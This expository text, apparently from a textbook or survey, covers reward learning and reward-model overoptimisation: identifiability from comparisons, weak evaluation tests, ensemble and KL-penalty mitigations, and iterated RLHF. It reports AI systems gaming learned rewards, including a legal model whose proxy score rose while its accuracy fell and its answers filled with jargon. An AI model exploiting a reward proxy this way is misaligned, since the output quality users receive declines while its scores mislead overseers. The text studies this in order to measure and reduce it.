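Comparisons can determine more about the reward than demonstrations can. Suppose people could compare a single step with an empty segment, whose reward is 0. If they prefer the step with probability P, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward of log(P/(1 − P)), so a preference of 73% means a reward of about 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step. If people never made mistakes, however, their choices would show only which segment was better, not by how much.

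People usually compare segments of equal length, so adding 2 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change which is higher. But in a maze where each step has a reward of -1, this change makes it +1, so the agent gets more reward by avoiding the exit. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on total reward can fail to identify the best behaviour when paths differ in length. They also show that, given unlimited data, comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

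A reward model for a language model has a similar ambiguity. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a number that depends only on the prompt to the scores doesn't change the differences between them. This is harmless when choosing between responses to one prompt, but a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another may not be comparable.

### What the usual tests can miss

The easiest test is to set aside some demonstrations or comparisons and calculate how probable the learned reward makes them (the held-out likelihood). The log-probability reward can pass this test perfectly and still lead the agent through the wrong door. Held-out data also tend to come from the same states as the training data. For the reaching robot of Tien and colleagues, for example, the learned reward predicted new preferences well but rarely led to success.

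A transfer environment can expose the fault with the doors because its layout is different, but it tests only the changes the experimenter makes. If red and blue objects are side by side in every test grid, as they are in the training grid, a learner that has confused the two colours still passes.

The expected value difference depends only on the policy that is best for the learned reward. Suppose three routes have true rewards of 10, 9 and −100, and learned rewards of 10, 0 and 9. The difference is 0 because the first route is best under both rewards. If the first route closes, the agent takes the third, whose true reward is 109 lower than the second's.

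A direct distance between the two reward functions would detect this error, but it first has to remove differences that don't matter, such as shaping and scale. A measure called EPIC does this by subtracting averages that cancel any shaping term, then calculating a distance from the correlation between the two rewards. The result depends on which states go into the averages, and a few bad errors may hardly affect it. For example, suppose 1,000 options have normally distributed true rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is exact for all but one, which it scores as 4 instead of −3. The correlation is still about 0.98, although an agent that picks the highest score will probably choose the option with the wrong score.

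Both measures require the true reward. Without it, an experimenter can change one feature at a time and check whether the learned reward responds as people would expect. This can reveal spurious features, as when Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. In Objectworld, bringing colour 2 close to a state near colour 1 raises the true reward from −1 to +1. The same change has no effect in states far from colour 1, so an experimenter who tested only those states would think colour 2 was irrelevant.

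### Why average error understates the danger

A test set weights states by how often they appear in the data, but an agent seeks out the states with the highest learned reward. Suppose 1,000 options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0. The average error is close to 0, but the highest score is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high. The figure is 1.5 for ten options and 4.9 for a million.

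That makes the score misleading, but it doesn't by itself make the choice bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider options that also differ in true reward. If true rewards and errors are independent, normal and centred on 0,

E[true reward | score] = score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

When both variances are 1, the best of 1,000 options has an average score of 4.6 and an average true reward of 2.3. Half of the apparent gain comes from error in the score, but stronger selection still raises the true reward.

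Optimising a learned reward can lower the true reward if the errors are largest for rare, bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible outputs. Their probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Optimisation multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

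| Optimisation | Chance of the rare output | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, but strong optimisation favours the worst output. In this pattern, called overoptimisation, the average learned reward rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect when the outputs get worse.

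*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error of the same size for every output does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect reward therefore doesn't always produce a peak followed by a decline.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

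Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10% for testing. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised language models against them using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

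They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_init(y | x)] over the optimised policy's responses, where π_init is the policy before optimisation. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

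where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β. It returns to 0 at twice that d, so a policy with four times the divergence of the best one is no better than the original. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The study also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well. Held-out accuracy may therefore be useful for ranking similar reward models, but it doesn't show how far a developer can safely optimise one.

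Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. Their model treats the true rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and selecting the best of these can only gain so much. With a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain is at most

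σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if p is 1 and K is unlimited, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests increasing K in proportion to log M, since a larger K risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the best gain grows slowly with M, but the exact formula is less certain because the first two fit almost equally well. They used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer who had only human labels would have to approximate. The theory accounts for similarity between responses only through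 p, although a reward model depends on that similarity.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar divergence in practice, with the reward continuing to rise during training while other evaluations peak and then decline. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a separate set of 320 examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

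### Ensembles and uncertainty

One approach is to train several reward models and distrust rewards on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared combining the rewards by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models give one response rewards of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all give a second response 4.5. The first response scores higher by the mean (5 to 4.5), but the second scores higher by the minimum (4.5 to 4) and by the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (4.5 to 3).

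A 7-billion-parameter gold model served as the true reward. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean showed some when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised final performance by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small additional penalty to stop it.

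An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. If five models had independent normal errors, there would be only about a 10% chance that all five overrated the same option out of 1,000 by more than one standard deviation. If they made identical errors, they would all overrate about 159 options by that much. Models with the same training data and features will share some errors, such as a preference for length, so they can agree on a reward that is wrong.

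The variance from a Gaussian process has the same weakness. It is low for any state whose features resemble those of a state with a well-known reward, even if the two states differ in a way the features don't capture. The evidence that using this variance improves behaviour is also weaker, since the cautious policy of Bajgar and colleagues showed no clear advantage.

### Staying near the data

Developers can also stop the policy from moving far from where it started. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

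r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)].

The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), so β has the same role as λ in the three-output example. In that example, a value of 0.1 would have given the improvement and avoided the decline, but finding that value requires some evidence about true quality.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't give a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation for a single reward model but noticeably reduced performance. With the minimum or the variance penalty, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

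A small divergence isn't always safe. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had already fallen to 33% when the logged KL divergence was about 0.007. Training logs often average KL divergence over tokens, so this figure may not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

### Labelling the states that the policy reaches

Ensembles and penalties make an agent more cautious where the reward is uncertain, but they don't provide the missing evidence. Developers can collect it by asking for new judgements on the optimised policy's responses, then retrain the reward model on those judgements and optimise the policy again. If the reward model has overrated a kind of response, the policy will produce more of it, and the new judgements can correct the mistake.

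In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, using eight random seeds for most methods. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and a gold model again labelled them. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

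Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only those from the latest round. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. The experiment used small models and a gold model that always applied the same standard, so it doesn't show how many rounds would be enough with human judges, who disagree and may prefer a confident wrong answer.
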